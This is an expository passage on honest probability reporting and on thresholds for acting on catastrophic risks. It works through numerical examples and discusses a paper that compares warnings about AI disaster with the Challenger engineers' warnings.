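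Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1%. If an official believes the chance is 0.5% but reports 2% to be on the safe side, the buyer spends $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. Another buyer, who stands to lose $1 billion, should buy the precaution if the chance is above 0.1%, and so would have bought it at 0.5% anyway. Reporting 0.5% leads both buyers to the right decision. It also keeps the official's track record usable, because nobody could tell later how much of a reported 2% was belief and how much was caution.

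Statistical corrections can also mix the probability of a catastrophe with the harm from misjudging it. James and colleagues penalize underestimates more than overestimates, so after removing selection bias, their method moves the estimate further towards 50%. If a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the probability is 1%, but their rule gives 1.8%. That may suit an investor who wants a margin of safety and has no other way to include one. But comparing the 1.8% with a threshold that already reflects the harm from underestimating the risk would count that harm twice.

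*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) rightly uses severity to set the threshold for concern, arguing that the larger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. It compares warnings about AI with those of Roger Boisjoly and other engineers before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. Those engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. The paper argues that people have to use rough probabilities whenever doing nothing is itself a choice.

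The usual objection to this principle is that it would forbid almost anything, since someone can always claim that a disaster would be big enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection only if the probabilities are still above the threshold for action after they are corrected. With a threshold of 0.1%, the corrected 2.3% and both of the half-corrected figures, 1.5% and 3.7%, are high enough, so further work on the forecaster's biases would not change the decision. With a threshold of 2%, a listener who corrected only for the response would get 1.5% and wrongly decide not to act.
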